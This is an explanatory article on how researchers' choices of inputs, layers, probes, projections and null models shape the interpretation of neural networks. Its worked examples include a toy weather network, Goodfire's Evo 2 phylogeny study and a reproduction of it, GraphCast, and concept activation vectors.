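# How domain experts choose inputs, probes and projections when interpreting neural networks

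## What must be chosen before a network's representations can be read

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through many steps of simple arithmetic. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that govern this arithmetic, adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are good. A network may therefore forecast the weather or play chess very well while its makers know little about what it has learned. Interpretability research tries to find out by examining the numbers that the network computes between input and output. This requires a series of decisions, and when the network's subject is the genome or the atmosphere, some of them require knowledge of that subject. Domain experts are people who have such knowledge, such as biologists or meteorologists. Interpretability researchers usually are not domain experts in this sense, because their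 subject is networks themselves.

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and produces a new list, called its activation for the input being processed. Just as three numbers specify a point in ordinary space, a list of several thousand numbers, common in large language models, specifies a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. Distances and angles in that space work as they do in three dimensions, even though nobody can picture it. The network's representation of its inputs is how the arrangement of these points encodes information about those inputs.

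### A layer of three numbers

A hypothetical network forecasts rain from a short weather report, and its middle layer has three numbers. Four reports give four activations in that layer.

| Report | Weather | Activation | First plus second | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | warm, pressure falling, coast | (9, 7, 2) | 16 | 2 |
| B | warm, pressure rising, inland | (7, 9, 0) | 16 | −2 |
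| C | cold, pressure falling, inland | (3, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 |
| D | cold, pressure rising, coast | (1, 3, 2) | 4 | −2 |

The first number is hard to interpret on its own because it is higher in warm weather than in cold and, at either temperature, higher when the pressure is falling. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. Combinations of the numbers are easier to interpret. The sum of the first two, which corresponds to the direction (1, 1, 0), depends only on temperature, and their difference, which corresponds to (1, −1, 0), depends only on pressure. A point's score along a direction is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so A scores 9 × 1 + 7 × (−1) + 2 × 0 = 2 for pressure. Several directions together span a subspace. These two span the plane where the third number is zero.

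Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat the idea that concepts correspond to directions as an approximation that works in some settings but fails in others, where a concept may follow a curve or spread over several subspaces.

### Five choices and what each does to the picture

To interpret this layer, or a real one, a researcher must choose which inputs to run, which layer to record, what quantity to look for and with what probe, how to project the points so they can be seen, and how to test the result. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, describe most of these choices for a well-known network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The inputs were review texts, the quantity was the writer's sentiment as a human labeller would judge it, and the method was to look at one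 neuron at a time. With these choices, a single neuron predicted sentiment as well as the best systems of 2017.

A probe is a simple model trained to predict a chosen quantity from activations. The common kind, a linear probe, multiplies the activation by a set of weights and adds a constant. To detect falling pressure, the weights can be (1, −1, 0) and the constant 0, so that a positive result means the pressure is falling. The probe has to be simple because a very flexible one could compute the pressure from whatever the activation contains, and its success would then reveal little about the network. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that somebody has to label the inputs, and that a probe can find only what its maker thought to look for.

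A poor choice of inputs can make a reasonable method produce a misleading probe. Suppose the analyst has only reports A and D. A natural probe uses the difference between their activations, (8, 4, 0), as its direction and puts the dividing line halfway between them. It classifies both reports correctly. But it classifies B, which is warm with rising pressure, as "falling" and C as "rising". Both are wrong, because falling pressure happened to come with warm weather in the two training reports and the probe relied mostly on temperature. Temperature is a confound here, meaning something that varies with the quantity studied and could produce the same pattern. A meteorologist would have asked for a warm report with rising pressure before trusting the probe.

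Something similar happens in real language models. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* describes a 2021 experiment on BERT, an early model for representing text. In one dataset, the sentences that most strongly activated a particular neuron suggested a single simple concept. The top sentences in a second dataset suggested a different concept, and those in a third suggested yet another.

The choice of layer matters as much. Suppose the next layer of the weather network passes on only the difference and the third number. The four activations become (2, 2), (−2, 0), (2, 0) and (−2, 2), which no longer encode temperature. An analyst who recorded only this layer would conclude that the network does not use temperature, while one who recorded only the earlier layer would think temperature was the main thing represented there. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026)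 reports earlier findings that, in image networks, classes become easier to separate with a linear classifier as depth increases, while the photographic detail in shallow layers gives way to more abstract content.

Projection reduces many dimensions to a few. Principal component analysis, or PCA, does this without labels. It finds the direction along which the points spread most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. In the middle layer of the weather network, the first component is temperature, with 86% of the variance, the usual measure of spread. Pressure follows with just under 10% and the coast with 5%. A plot of the first component shows a warm clump and a cold clump but doesn't show pressure, even if the forecast of rain depends on pressure alone. UMAP, a nonlinear method for drawing high-dimensional points in two dimensions, links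 each point to its nearest neighbours and arranges the drawing so that linked points stay close. Since A lies nearest to B, and C to D, UMAP would also tend to draw a warm pair and a cold pair.

A second axis would reveal the pressure if there were three dimensions, but it may not when there are thousands. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to classify two properties of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. It classified both perfectly on new data. Yet in the layer just before the output, the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%, and plots of the top components showed clear clusters only for the easy one. The experiments in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) added more easy properties, and each pushed the hard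 one down by another component. With four easy properties, a viewer could barely have detected the hard one unless the points were labelled.

The result must then be tested against a null model, which is shuffled or rewired data that shows what a statistic looks like when the claimed structure is absent. The weather example needs this test because it has only four reports, represented as points in three dimensions, so some linear probe will fit any labelling of them, even one chosen by coin toss. For probes, the standard null model uses random labels. Barez and colleagues give a measure called selectivity, which is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. Here that is 100% minus 100%, or zero, so the probe's perfect accuracy is no evidence for the claimed structure.

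Even a probe that passes shows only that the information is present. To learn whether the network uses it, researchers intervene by changing or deleting part of an activation and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Deleting the pressure direction from report A turns (9, 7, 2) into (8, 8, 2). If the forecast then changes as expected, that is good evidence that the network was using the direction. An unchanged forecast doesn't settle the question, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

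Astronomers made several of these choices in *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a paper on a network that separates genuine detections in the sky from spurious ones. They recorded the last hidden layer, where they expected the patterns most relevant to the task. When there were too many inputs, they took a random sample that kept the class proportions. They used a nonlinear projection into two dimensions.

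Competent researchers can make these choices differently, and Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much their conclusions then differ. The study examined circuits, the subsets of a network's components and connections that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour. It used a simple behaviour, in which GPT-2 small, an old language model, completes a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. Mahale combined different options for seven kinds of analytic setting, all with published precedents, and ran 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a conclusion, and two conclusions picked at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common conclusion placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers, and the second most common placed it mainly in the late layers. A reader of a single published circuit could not have detected this disagreement. Much of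 it came from differences in circuit size. With size held fixed and only the layers compared, disagreement fell to 27%, lower than for random circuits of the same size, so the circuits do carry information. The study covered only one model and one task, so it cannot show how general the problem is.

### What "expert" means

"Expert" can describe a person trained in the subject, or subject knowledge used in the analysis, whoever supplies it. For example, a programmer who has never studied biology can use expert labels for a probe by downloading entries from a database that biologists have curated.

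Most studies that bear on the value of expertise vary the knowledge used, comparing an analysis that has curated labels or carefully picked inputs with one that doesn't. Hardly any keep the method fixed and vary the person using it. Few studies in the neighbouring field of explainable AI involve people at all. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 explainable AI papers, of which they identified 128 that had tested explanations on people. Many of the 128 did not disclose the participants' expertise, and a number had only two or three domain experts. The keyword search will have missed some such papers, but even ten times as many would make up only 7% of the total.

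The label "expert" does not always mean training in the subject. In the "expert pilot evaluation" of *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the experts were five doctoral students working on interpretability or explainability. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) is one of the few studies to compare lay and expert participants, and it found no significant difference in how well they interpreted the activations of image networks. But its experts knew about networks, and recognising a natural image takes no special training, so the result is little evidence about whether a geneticist would see more than a programmer in the activations of a genome model.

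*Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) comes closer to studying subject expertise. Its participants judged a classifier's right and wrong answers on ordinary digits and on digits in Kannada, a script of southern India. The study concerns explanations of outputs rather than activations, but it also mentions a finding that fingerprint specialists beat novices at matching fingerprints and did no better on upside-down faces. If the same holds for interpreting networks, domain experts should have no advantage outside their domain.

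The results probably depend on who makes these choices. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) reviews studies in which independent teams tested the same hypothesis on the same data and regularly reached conflicting conclusions. In one, 73 teams worked on a question about immigration policy, and their estimates varied substantially. But without a comparable experiment on activations, nobody knows how much of an expert's contribution a good database could replace.

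### From chosen to automated analysis

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two ways of working. A researcher can start from a concept and look for the part of the network that corresponds to it, or take the network apart and then ask what each part does. The pressure probe is an extreme case of the first approach, because a person picked the reports, the layer, the quantity and the labels. PCA and UMAP require fewer choices in advance. A person still picks the inputs and the layer, but spread (in PCA) or nearness (in UMAP) determines what the plot shows, and someone then has to recognise what the clusters are.

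A sparse autoencoder takes over more of the search. It is a second network, trained without labels to rebuild each activation from a few entries of a large learned dictionary of directions. In its basic form, training makes this quantity small:

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here h is the activation, D is the dictionary, and z lists how much of each dictionary entry goes into the reconstruction of h. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises heavy use of the dictionary, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

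For the weather network, four entries would be enough: (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0), (−1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Report A is then 8 of the first entry, 1 of the second and 2 of the fourth, while report B is 8 of the first and 1 of the third. Each entry is a feature. The feature (1, −1, 0) is active only on A and C, the two reports with falling pressure, and nobody had to think of pressure beforehand. A dictionary with one entry for each report would be sparser still, but we would learn nothing about the weather from it. The resulting dictionary depends on the inputs, the number of entries and λ, and a person usually sets all three.

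Dictionaries for large language models can hold millions of features, too many for people to name. In automated labelling, a language model describes each feature from the inputs that activate it. The description is then scored by how well it predicts the feature's activity on other inputs. The most automated approach uses an interpretability agent, a language model that proposes hypotheses about a network, runs experiments on it with tools such as probes and interventions, and revises the hypotheses based on the results.

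In the automated process that Barez and colleagues propose, software finds candidate features, ranks and describes them, and runs the routine checks. People still define the scope and criteria, adjust priorities, audit a sample of the descriptions (5% is the example given), look into failures and decide what the findings mean. The survey lists domain knowledge and scepticism among the things that automated systems lack or handle poorly.

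How much knowledge auditing requires depends on the network. In *C²R* (2026), a study of sparse autoencoders in a language model, three annotators with high-school-level English repeated the automated scoring of 30 features, and their predictions of when a feature would be active matched the language model's 97.3% of the time. High-school-level English is a reasonable standard for everyday text, but for a feature that is active on certain stretches of DNA, an annotator would need to know biology to tell whether a description is good or merely fluent.

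Researchers also make some decisions before the first automated step. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of software that finds circuits automatically. Before running it, a researcher has to define the task and assemble the dataset on which the network performs it, and someone still has to work out afterward what the components do.

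## Choosing the inputs

To find the pressure direction in the weather network's middle layer, an analyst needs reports that differ in pressure but not in temperature. Reports A and D, which caused the earlier probe's error, differ in both, so adding more reports like them would not separate pressure from temperature. The analyst could instead write a new report, E, that is identical to A except that the pressure is rising. Subtracting E's activation, (7, 9, 2), from A's, (9, 7, 2), gives the pressure direction, (2, −2, 0).

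A good set of inputs varies the quantity of interest while its confounds stay fixed or vary independently of it. Choosing such a set requires knowing the confounds, which usually takes knowledge of the subject.

### Pairs, templates, averages and samples

Matched inputs can reveal information that an ordinary probe misses. Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, asked whether a language model's activation at the end of an arithmetic word problem still contains a digit from the question. The study made ten copies of each question that differed only in the last digit of one number. It subtracted the ten copies' average activation from each copy's activation, which removed everything they shared, and trained a probe on the remainder. On kinds of problem it had not been trained on, the probe gave the right digit 79% to 88% of the time on average in three models and 92% to 97% of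 the time in a fourth, compared with 10% for guessing. A probe given one question at a time scored 12% to 27%, and no more than 52% even after 45,000 training questions. The activation did contain the digit, but the digit had only a small effect on it.

The matched probe needs all ten copies, so it can show that a digit is present but cannot decode a new question. The study also found that every word or number it varied, even a colour word in an irrelevant sentence, left a trace at the end of the prompt. A probe that seems to detect a computed sum may therefore be detecting the numbers being added.

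Biologists can rarely change only one property of a gene, but they can look for natural sequences that match in other respects. Guntoro, Dack and colleagues (2026), in *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes*, used the activations of Evo 2, a model that the Arc Institute trained to predict DNA one base at a time, to detect antibiotic-resistance genes. They paired each resistance gene with another gene from the same genome. The partner's length had to be within 20% of the resistance gene's, and its GC content, the share of its bases that are G or C, within five percentage points. They also excluded partners that overlapped mobile elements, defence systems and several other kinds of region. Mobile elements often carry resistance genes, so a gene from one could be an unlabelled positive, which a programmer might not have considered. With 2,229 pairs, a linear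 probe ranked a random resistance gene above a random partner gene about 89% of the time.

A controlled template extends the pair to a range of values. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used templates to check directions they had associated with emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one template, a user says they took some number of milligrams of Tylenol for back pain, and only the number changes, from a safe dose to a dangerous one. The activations along the emotion directions changed with the dose. Writing this template requires knowing which doses are dangerous.

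Because a template holds so much fixed, the result may apply only to that template. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) identified a circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 sentences that called for a singular or plural verb. The sentences were written in several templates, which fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group and hardly at all between groups. An analyst who used only one group would have found a consistent circuit and could easily have mistaken it for the model's general way of choosing a verb.

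The opposite approach is to let everything else vary and take an average. To find the emotion directions, Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, spread over 100 topics. They averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and subtracted the mean over all emotions. Topics and plots differ from story to story, so they largely cancel out, but anything that regularly accompanies an emotion stays in the average. If most of the sad stories took place in hospitals, the average for sadness would also reflect the hospital setting. The researchers reduced such confounds by removing the directions along which activations on emotionally neutral text varied most, but they thought some probably remained.

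When researchers can name a confound, they can choose a sample in which it doesn't correlate with the quantity they are probing for. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows why accuracy alone cannot reveal that a probe's score depends on a confound. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it criticises it, and let N be the same for the food. One probe computes T and another computes T + 0.8N. The second probe gives reviews that praise the service a score of at least 1 and reviews that criticise it at most 0.8. Both probes therefore separate the two groups perfectly, but the second probe's score changes by 0.8 when only the opinion of the food changes.

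Klein trained probes on reviews in which food and service agreed 90% of the time, then compared the probes that were statistically as accurate as the best one. Rewriting only the food part of a review changed these probes' service scores. The change was 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service in one language model, and 25% to 63% in another. When food and service agreed only half the time in the training reviews, most of this systematic effect disappeared, though up to 28% remained for some probes.

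A sample can also introduce a confound that is absent from the wider domain. People write product reviews in the first person about equally often whether they are pleased or not. But when Klein picked reviews in which first-person wording was correlated with negative sentiment, the probes came to depend on that wording more than on words like "not", which are more common in negative reviews generally. An expert would have found this confound by checking the sample itself, but not by listing only the confounds known in the field.

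### Evo 2 and the tree of life

*Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025), by the interpretability research company Goodfire, combines sampling and averaging. The researchers wanted to know whether Evo 2 represents phylogeny, the evolutionary relationships between species. Biologists already have a good reference for these relationships, so the researchers could compare distances between activations with distances on a known tree.

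The inputs came from more than 2,400 bacterial species in the Genome Taxonomy Database. The evolutionary distance between two species is the total length of the branches connecting them on the database's tree, which reflects the number of mutational differences in 120 marker genes. Choosing this measure required someone who knew that the tree existed and that its branch lengths were more informative than family and order names, which indicate only whether two species belong to the same group.

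Biologists usually infer a tree by comparing versions of the same gene in different species. Using shared genes here would have confounded the results, because close relatives have nearly identical versions of a gene, and nearly identical inputs give nearly identical activations whatever a model has learned. *Intrinsic Evaluation of DNA Embeddings in Genome Language Models* found this correlation between sequence similarity and activations in DNA models, using yeast. To avoid the problem, Goodfire instead drew random regions of 4,000 bases from each species independently, covering about 5% of the genome, or about 50 regions for a typical bacterial genome of four million bases.

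The researchers recorded layer 24 of 32 because probes that predicted taxonomic groups worked best there. This choice required biological labels but little biological judgement. The results therefore describe the layer where taxonomy is easiest to find, which may not be typical of the network. Other researchers have chosen different layers for other purposes. Guntoro and colleagues used layer 26 of Evo 2, where an earlier sparse autoencoder had found features for genes and other basic elements. In *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models*, Tai (2025) stopped at layer 10 of the original Evo because the activations became numerically unstable at layer 11.

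Within each region, Goodfire averaged the activations over only the last 2,000 bases. Evo 2 processes DNA in order, so its activation at the start of a region can contain very little information about the species. After 2,000 bases, roughly the length of two bacterial genes, the activation can draw on more DNA. Choosing this cutoff requires some idea of how much DNA is needed before a genome's characteristic patterns appear. The researchers then averaged over all the regions of a species. The genes differ from one region to the next, so their effects tend to cancel out, leaving what is common to the whole genome.

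The result was one point per species. UMAP plots of the points showed branching shapes, with species of the same class clustered together. To measure the pattern, the researchers linked each point to its 27 nearest neighbours, the smallest number that joined all the species into a single network. They measured the distance between two species along the shortest path through these links. If points lie on a curved surface, a path that follows the surface can be more meaningful than a straight line through empty space. A curved, low-dimensional shape along which some quantity varies is called a feature manifold.

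Path distance rose roughly in proportion to evolutionary distance, except among the most distant pairs. Almost all of those pairs included a species from the order Mycoplasmatales. This exception would not surprise a biologist, because species in this order have no cell walls, need sterols to grow, have unusually small genomes and use ambiguous stop codons (stop codons are the triplets of bases that normally end a gene). Goodfire suggests that the network of neighbours may not capture such an isolated group well. An analyst without this knowledge might have looked for a bug or dropped the outliers.

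The researchers also fitted a flat subspace by minimising the error in the distances it predicts. With ten dimensions, the correlation with evolutionary distance was 0.98, and the subspace contained about 70% of the variance in the activations. To test it on new species, they held out about 20 whole branches of the tree at a time, a fifth of all the species, and the correlation was about 0.9. Holding out species without regard to branches was too easy a test, which the researchers could recognise by considering how the species were related. The subspace did as well on those species as on its training data, because a held-out species usually had close relatives there.

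### What the correlation means

Critics of the study doubt that it found a representation of evolution. Sampling random regions removes shared genes from the comparison, but not a genome's overall composition. Related bacteria tend to have similar GC content, similar frequencies of short combinations of bases, and similar preferences among codons that specify the same amino acid, and all three vary between groups. Every region carries some of this signature, and averaging over 50 regions makes it clearer.

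On this view, evolutionary distance will appear in any model that gives similar DNA similar activations. The critics imagine a case where evolution consists only of changes to single bases, so that each genome can be represented as a list of the base at every position. Distances between these lists would follow the tree very well, though nothing in them represents ancestry. This list would not work with Goodfire's random regions, but a list of how often each short combination of bases occurs would.

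Goodfire's own analysis supports much of the objection. Its researchers counted how often each combination of up to four bases occurs in each genome, giving 340 frequencies per genome. Using these frequencies, a standard prediction method predicted the species' positions in the ten-dimensional subspace with a correlation of about 0.9. The researchers describe the signal as a genomic "style", like an author's writing style. They also say Evo 2 may have memorised particular sequences that identify a group.

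One reply is that composition is also a product of evolution. Codon choice is tied to transcription rates, which are optimised in fast-growing species, and GC content may reflect the way cells repair their DNA. Another reply is that researchers can learn something about how networks organise information from a compact shape in the activations, whatever the shape represents. Critics answer that a simple encoding of DNA similarity would probably produce a compact shape too, so finding one is only weak evidence that Evo 2 uses phylogeny to make its predictions.

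The study shows that relatedness can be recovered from the activations, but the critics seem right that it doesn't show the stronger claim that Evo 2 represents relatedness apart from composition. To help settle this, a microbiologist could choose distant relatives with nearly the same composition and close relatives whose composition differs. If distances between activations still followed the tree, composition could not be the whole explanation. The microbiologist could also build a tree from the activations and compare its branching with the reference tree, since a table of distances is a poor summary of a tree.

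Even if a model represents true ancestry, it might make little use of that representation. Arcadia Science's *MSA-based pLMs encode evolutionary distance but don’t reliably exploit it* (2026) examines MSA Pairformer, a protein model that takes a set of related sequences and gives each a weight. The weights tended to be higher for closer relatives of the target protein, most clearly in certain layers. Yet giving all the sequences equal weight often led to better predictions of which parts of the protein touch. Evo 2 may differ, but only an intervention could show whether it uses what it represents about ancestry.

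### A weaker reproduction

*(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026) reports an independent attempt to repeat the study, which took four and a half days on a single graphics processor. The attempt used 2,458 species and followed the published choices of layer, region length, averaging and number of neighbours. It found the same pattern, but much weaker.

| Measure compared with evolutionary distance | Correlation in Goodfire's study | Correlation in the reproduction |
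|---|---|---|
| Direct cosine comparison | 0.80 | 0.105 |
| Path distance | 0.78 | 0.379 |
| Ten-dimensional subspace | 0.98 | 0.504 |

Goodfire's 0.98 and the 0.504 are both results on the data used for fitting, so the comparison between the two subspace figures is fair and the gap is real. The write-up's description of 0.98 as a result on held-out branches is incorrect, as is its warning that the figures are not comparable.

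The choice of species is the main suspected cause of the gap between the two teams' results. The reproduction used whatever bacteria were in three files of Evo 2's training data, and these may include many species from well-studied groups and few from others. In the sparse parts of the tree, a species' 27 nearest neighbours could then be quite distant relatives, which would distort the paths. Goodfire may have spread its species more evenly, but its write-up does not explain how it picked them. A smaller intermediate run gave a somewhat cleaner plot, which fits this explanation, but nobody has tested it by rerunning the analysis on an even sample. Differences in how the two teams fitted the subspace could also explain part of the gap.

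The reproduction also had to remove the tags in the files that named each organism's taxonomic group, because a tag left in the DNA would have given Evo 2 the label along with the input.

Goodfire reports that its study took "substantial manual effort" and hopes agents will eventually do such work. An agent would need a record of all these choices, including the ones a biologist would not think to write down.

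### When species is the confound

Goodfire's inputs suit questions about species but could be a poor choice for questions about genes. Tai wanted to predict whether bacteria resist an antibiotic, including species absent from the training data. GC content and codon usage are confounds in this task. If most of the resistant genomes in a sample belong to one group of bacteria, a probe can succeed by detecting the group, but it will then fail on another group that has the same resistance gene. Guntoro and colleagues dealt with this problem by taking both members of each pair from the same genome.

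Averaging over the genome also dilutes the signal from a resistance gene, which may take up less than 0.1% of the genome. Tai divided each genome into about a thousand windows, so a gene that fits in one window has a weight of about one in a thousand in a plain average. On one set of unseen species, a classifier that compared genomes with their nearest neighbours scored 0.515 with plain averages and 0.926 with a method that preserved local patterns, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

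On a second set of unseen species, plain averages did better with most classifiers. Tai's explanation is that some bacteria acquire resistance through a compact gene that moves between species, while others rely on changes spread over the chromosome, which an average preserves. In later work on predicting which genetic variants cause disease, Goodfire also replaced plain averages, which blur features across positions, with a summary of which features occur together.

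### Circling a trough in GraphCast

Researchers in the DNA studies assembled many inputs, but a meteorologist can also select locations within a single input, because the state of the atmosphere at one moment covers thousands of them. Tempest, Beylich and Craig built a tool for doing this with GraphCast, a neural network that forecasts the weather six hours at a time (*Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models*, 2026). The small version they used represents the globe as 10,242 points. It computes 512 numbers at each point in each of 16 steps, or about 84 million numbers for one forecast.

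The user circles something of interest on an ordinary weather map. The tool runs PCA on the activations inside the circle, then applies the components to the whole globe to show where else the same pattern occurs.

For a forecast in March 2016, the researchers circled a trough, an elongated area of low pressure, over North America. The first component was negative west of the trough and positive east of it. The same pattern appeared at other troughs in the northern mid-latitudes but was weaker in the south. A day later, a trough south of Greenland had moved east, and the pattern had moved with it. In a forecast for June 2017, when the waves were less distinct, the pattern was tilted the other way and harder to see across the hemisphere.

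The tool also measures cosine similarity, which is 1 when two activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It picks a random point inside the circle and compares the activation there with those at all other points on the globe. With the circle over North America, the map showed nothing obvious. The researchers then drew a smaller circle over the North Atlantic, using the same network and forecast, and the map showed a pattern of mid-latitude waves.

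Oddly, the new pattern left out the North American trough. The researchers suggest that the pressure there may not have been low enough. The size of the circle may also matter. The first circle had a radius of 20 degrees and contained about 300 of the network's points, while the second had a radius of just under 6 degrees and contained about 26. A random point in the large circle could easily have fallen outside the trough. Repeating the comparison from every point in each circle would show whether the location or the random choice of point made the difference.

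The researchers' other example was humidity. They circled part of Africa that includes the Sahel, where moist air from the south gives way to dry desert air over a short distance. The first component closely followed the humidity map in the tropics, and less closely towards 50 degrees of latitude. The Sahel also makes it easier to distinguish humidity from temperature, because its dry side is hotter in June, whereas moist air is also warm over most of the globe.

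Both examples rest on comparing maps by eye for two or three dates, and the researchers present the tool as a way to generate hypotheses. It lets a meteorologist try an idea in minutes, but someone who keeps moving the circle until a familiar pattern appears will probably find one. A promising circle therefore needs testing on forecasts that weren't used to choose it.

### When the dataset changes the explanation

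Researchers who study image networks met the same problem earlier. Many of their methods explain a network using a probe dataset, a collection of images in which people have labelled concepts such as "chair" or "dog". In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues kept the network and the methods fixed and changed only this dataset. The network classified scenes, and both datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, had labels for objects and their parts.

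One method labels a neuron with the concept that best matches its activity. When it was applied using two datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, 60 of 123 neurons received very different labels. One neuron was labeled a pool table detector using ADE20k and a horse detector using Pascal. Another method finds a direction in activation space for each concept. For 32 concepts, the directions from the two datasets had an average cosine similarity of 0.078, so they were almost at right angles. Yet both sets of directions detected their concepts fairly well. Klein later described this situation, in which equally accurate probes measure different mixtures of things.

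The researchers suspect that the datasets' contents explain much of the difference. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. The researchers recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. This is sensible for explaining what a network usually does, but it makes confounds harder to break. If training images of horses nearly always show grass, a dataset that resembles them will too, and an analyst who wants to separate horses from grass needs some unusual pictures of horses without grass.

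Later work has found similar sensitivity in language models. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) trained a linear probe to detect whether a question was answerable, using ten slightly different splits of the training data. The probe's performance on other datasets varied widely from split to split. Features from a sparse autoencoder depended less on the probe's dataset because the autoencoder had already been trained on other text.

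*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) presents a method that labels a neuron on many resampled versions of the probe dataset. It reports the uncertainty in the label as a set of possible concepts, with a statistical guarantee on the chance that the set includes the right one. Resampling protects against labels that depend on the chance selection of images, but it can't add kinds of image that the dataset lacks. If the dataset has no horses, for example, resampling would never reveal that a supposed pool-table neuron also responds to them.

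## Choosing the quantity to look for and the probe

After choosing the inputs, a researcher who wants to use a probe must label each input with its value of the quantity to look for. The label can be a category, such as "pressure falling", or a number, such as the pressure itself. The researcher must also choose a type of classifier and decide what score would count as a finding.

### Fitting and scoring a linear probe

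For a yes-or-no label, a linear probe turns an activation h into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ)

Here w · h is the activation's score along the direction w, computed as in the weather example. The constant b shifts the score, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to make this quantity small:

−(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + α‖w‖²

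The sum runs over the N labelled inputs, and y is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The first term is large when the probe gives the right answer a low probability. The second term penalises large weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. This makes it harder for the probe to fit chance patterns in the sample. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses this form to test whether a model's activations distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

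If the label has several categories, the probe has a set of weights for each. If the label is a number, the probe predicts ŷ = w · h + b, and the usual score is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the average label. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing the average. Researchers compute these scores on inputs that they kept out of the training.

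Random labels can reveal that a probe is too flexible, but they can't reveal that the real label was easy to guess from the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score of a predictor that has only some simple facts about the input, and the ceiling is the best score possible with the whole input. The useful number is then

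(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Choosing the simple facts can require knowledge of the subject. In one example, Garg probed scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, for how precisely a gene's average activity can be estimated from a group of cells. This depends on how much the gene really varies from cell to cell, but also on sequencing depth, which is roughly how many molecules the machine counted in each cell. Garg therefore used depth alone as the floor. In one dataset, the probe's R² was 0.81 and the floor was 0.60, so the probe covered 57% of the distance from the floor to the ceiling. In another, the R² was only 0.57, but the floor was 0.13 and the probe covered 52%. Comparing only the raw scores would make the model seem much better at representing the quantity in the first dataset.

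Some labels can be predicted almost as accurately from the text as from the activations. Earlier researchers trained probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations, with accuracies of 94% to 98%. Garg found that a classifier using only the wording of the conversations reached 92% to 98%. The conversations were role-played to reveal these attributes, so we can't tell from the probes' accuracy whether the chatbot represents its users.

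The choice of label usually matters more than the choice of classifier, because a more flexible classifier can make up for an awkward label only by doing part of the computation itself.

### Concepts supplied by the user

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) described an early method that let people probe for their own concepts by collecting examples, without a large labelled dataset. To investigate whether an image classifier relies on stripes to recognise zebras, a user collects photos of striped things and some random photos. A linear classifier then learns to separate the network's activations for the two sets. The concept activation vector for stripes is the direction perpendicular to the boundary between them, pointing towards the striped photos' activations.

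The method then measures how the network's output responds to the concept:

S = ∇s(h) · v

Here s is the network's score for "zebra", h is the activation for one image, and v is the concept vector scaled to length 1. The gradient ∇s(h) lists how fast the score rises as each number in the activation rises. Suppose the weather network's score for rain is three times the first number minus three times the second, so its gradient is (3, −3, 0). S is about 4.2 along the pressure direction and zero along the temperature direction. A probe would find both quantities in this layer, but S shows that only pressure affects the forecast.

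The result for a class is the share of its images for which S is positive. Any set of photos, even a random one, produces some vector, so Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times, with different random photos. They rejected concepts whose results did not differ consistently from one half. This test removed a spurious finding that dots mattered for zebras in one layer. Thirty photos per concept from an image search were enough to show that arms were important to how a network classified dumbbells.

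The researchers also tried the method on a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4 using photos of the retina. The concepts were signs doctors use in diagnosis. For the most severe grade, the important concepts were the ones a doctor would expect. For grade 1, the network also relied on a kind of aneurysm more typical of grade 2, and it often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight. This shows what an expert can contribute, since noticing the mismatch requires knowing which signs belong to which grade. But it is a single consultation, and nobody reported whether acting on her advice improved the network.

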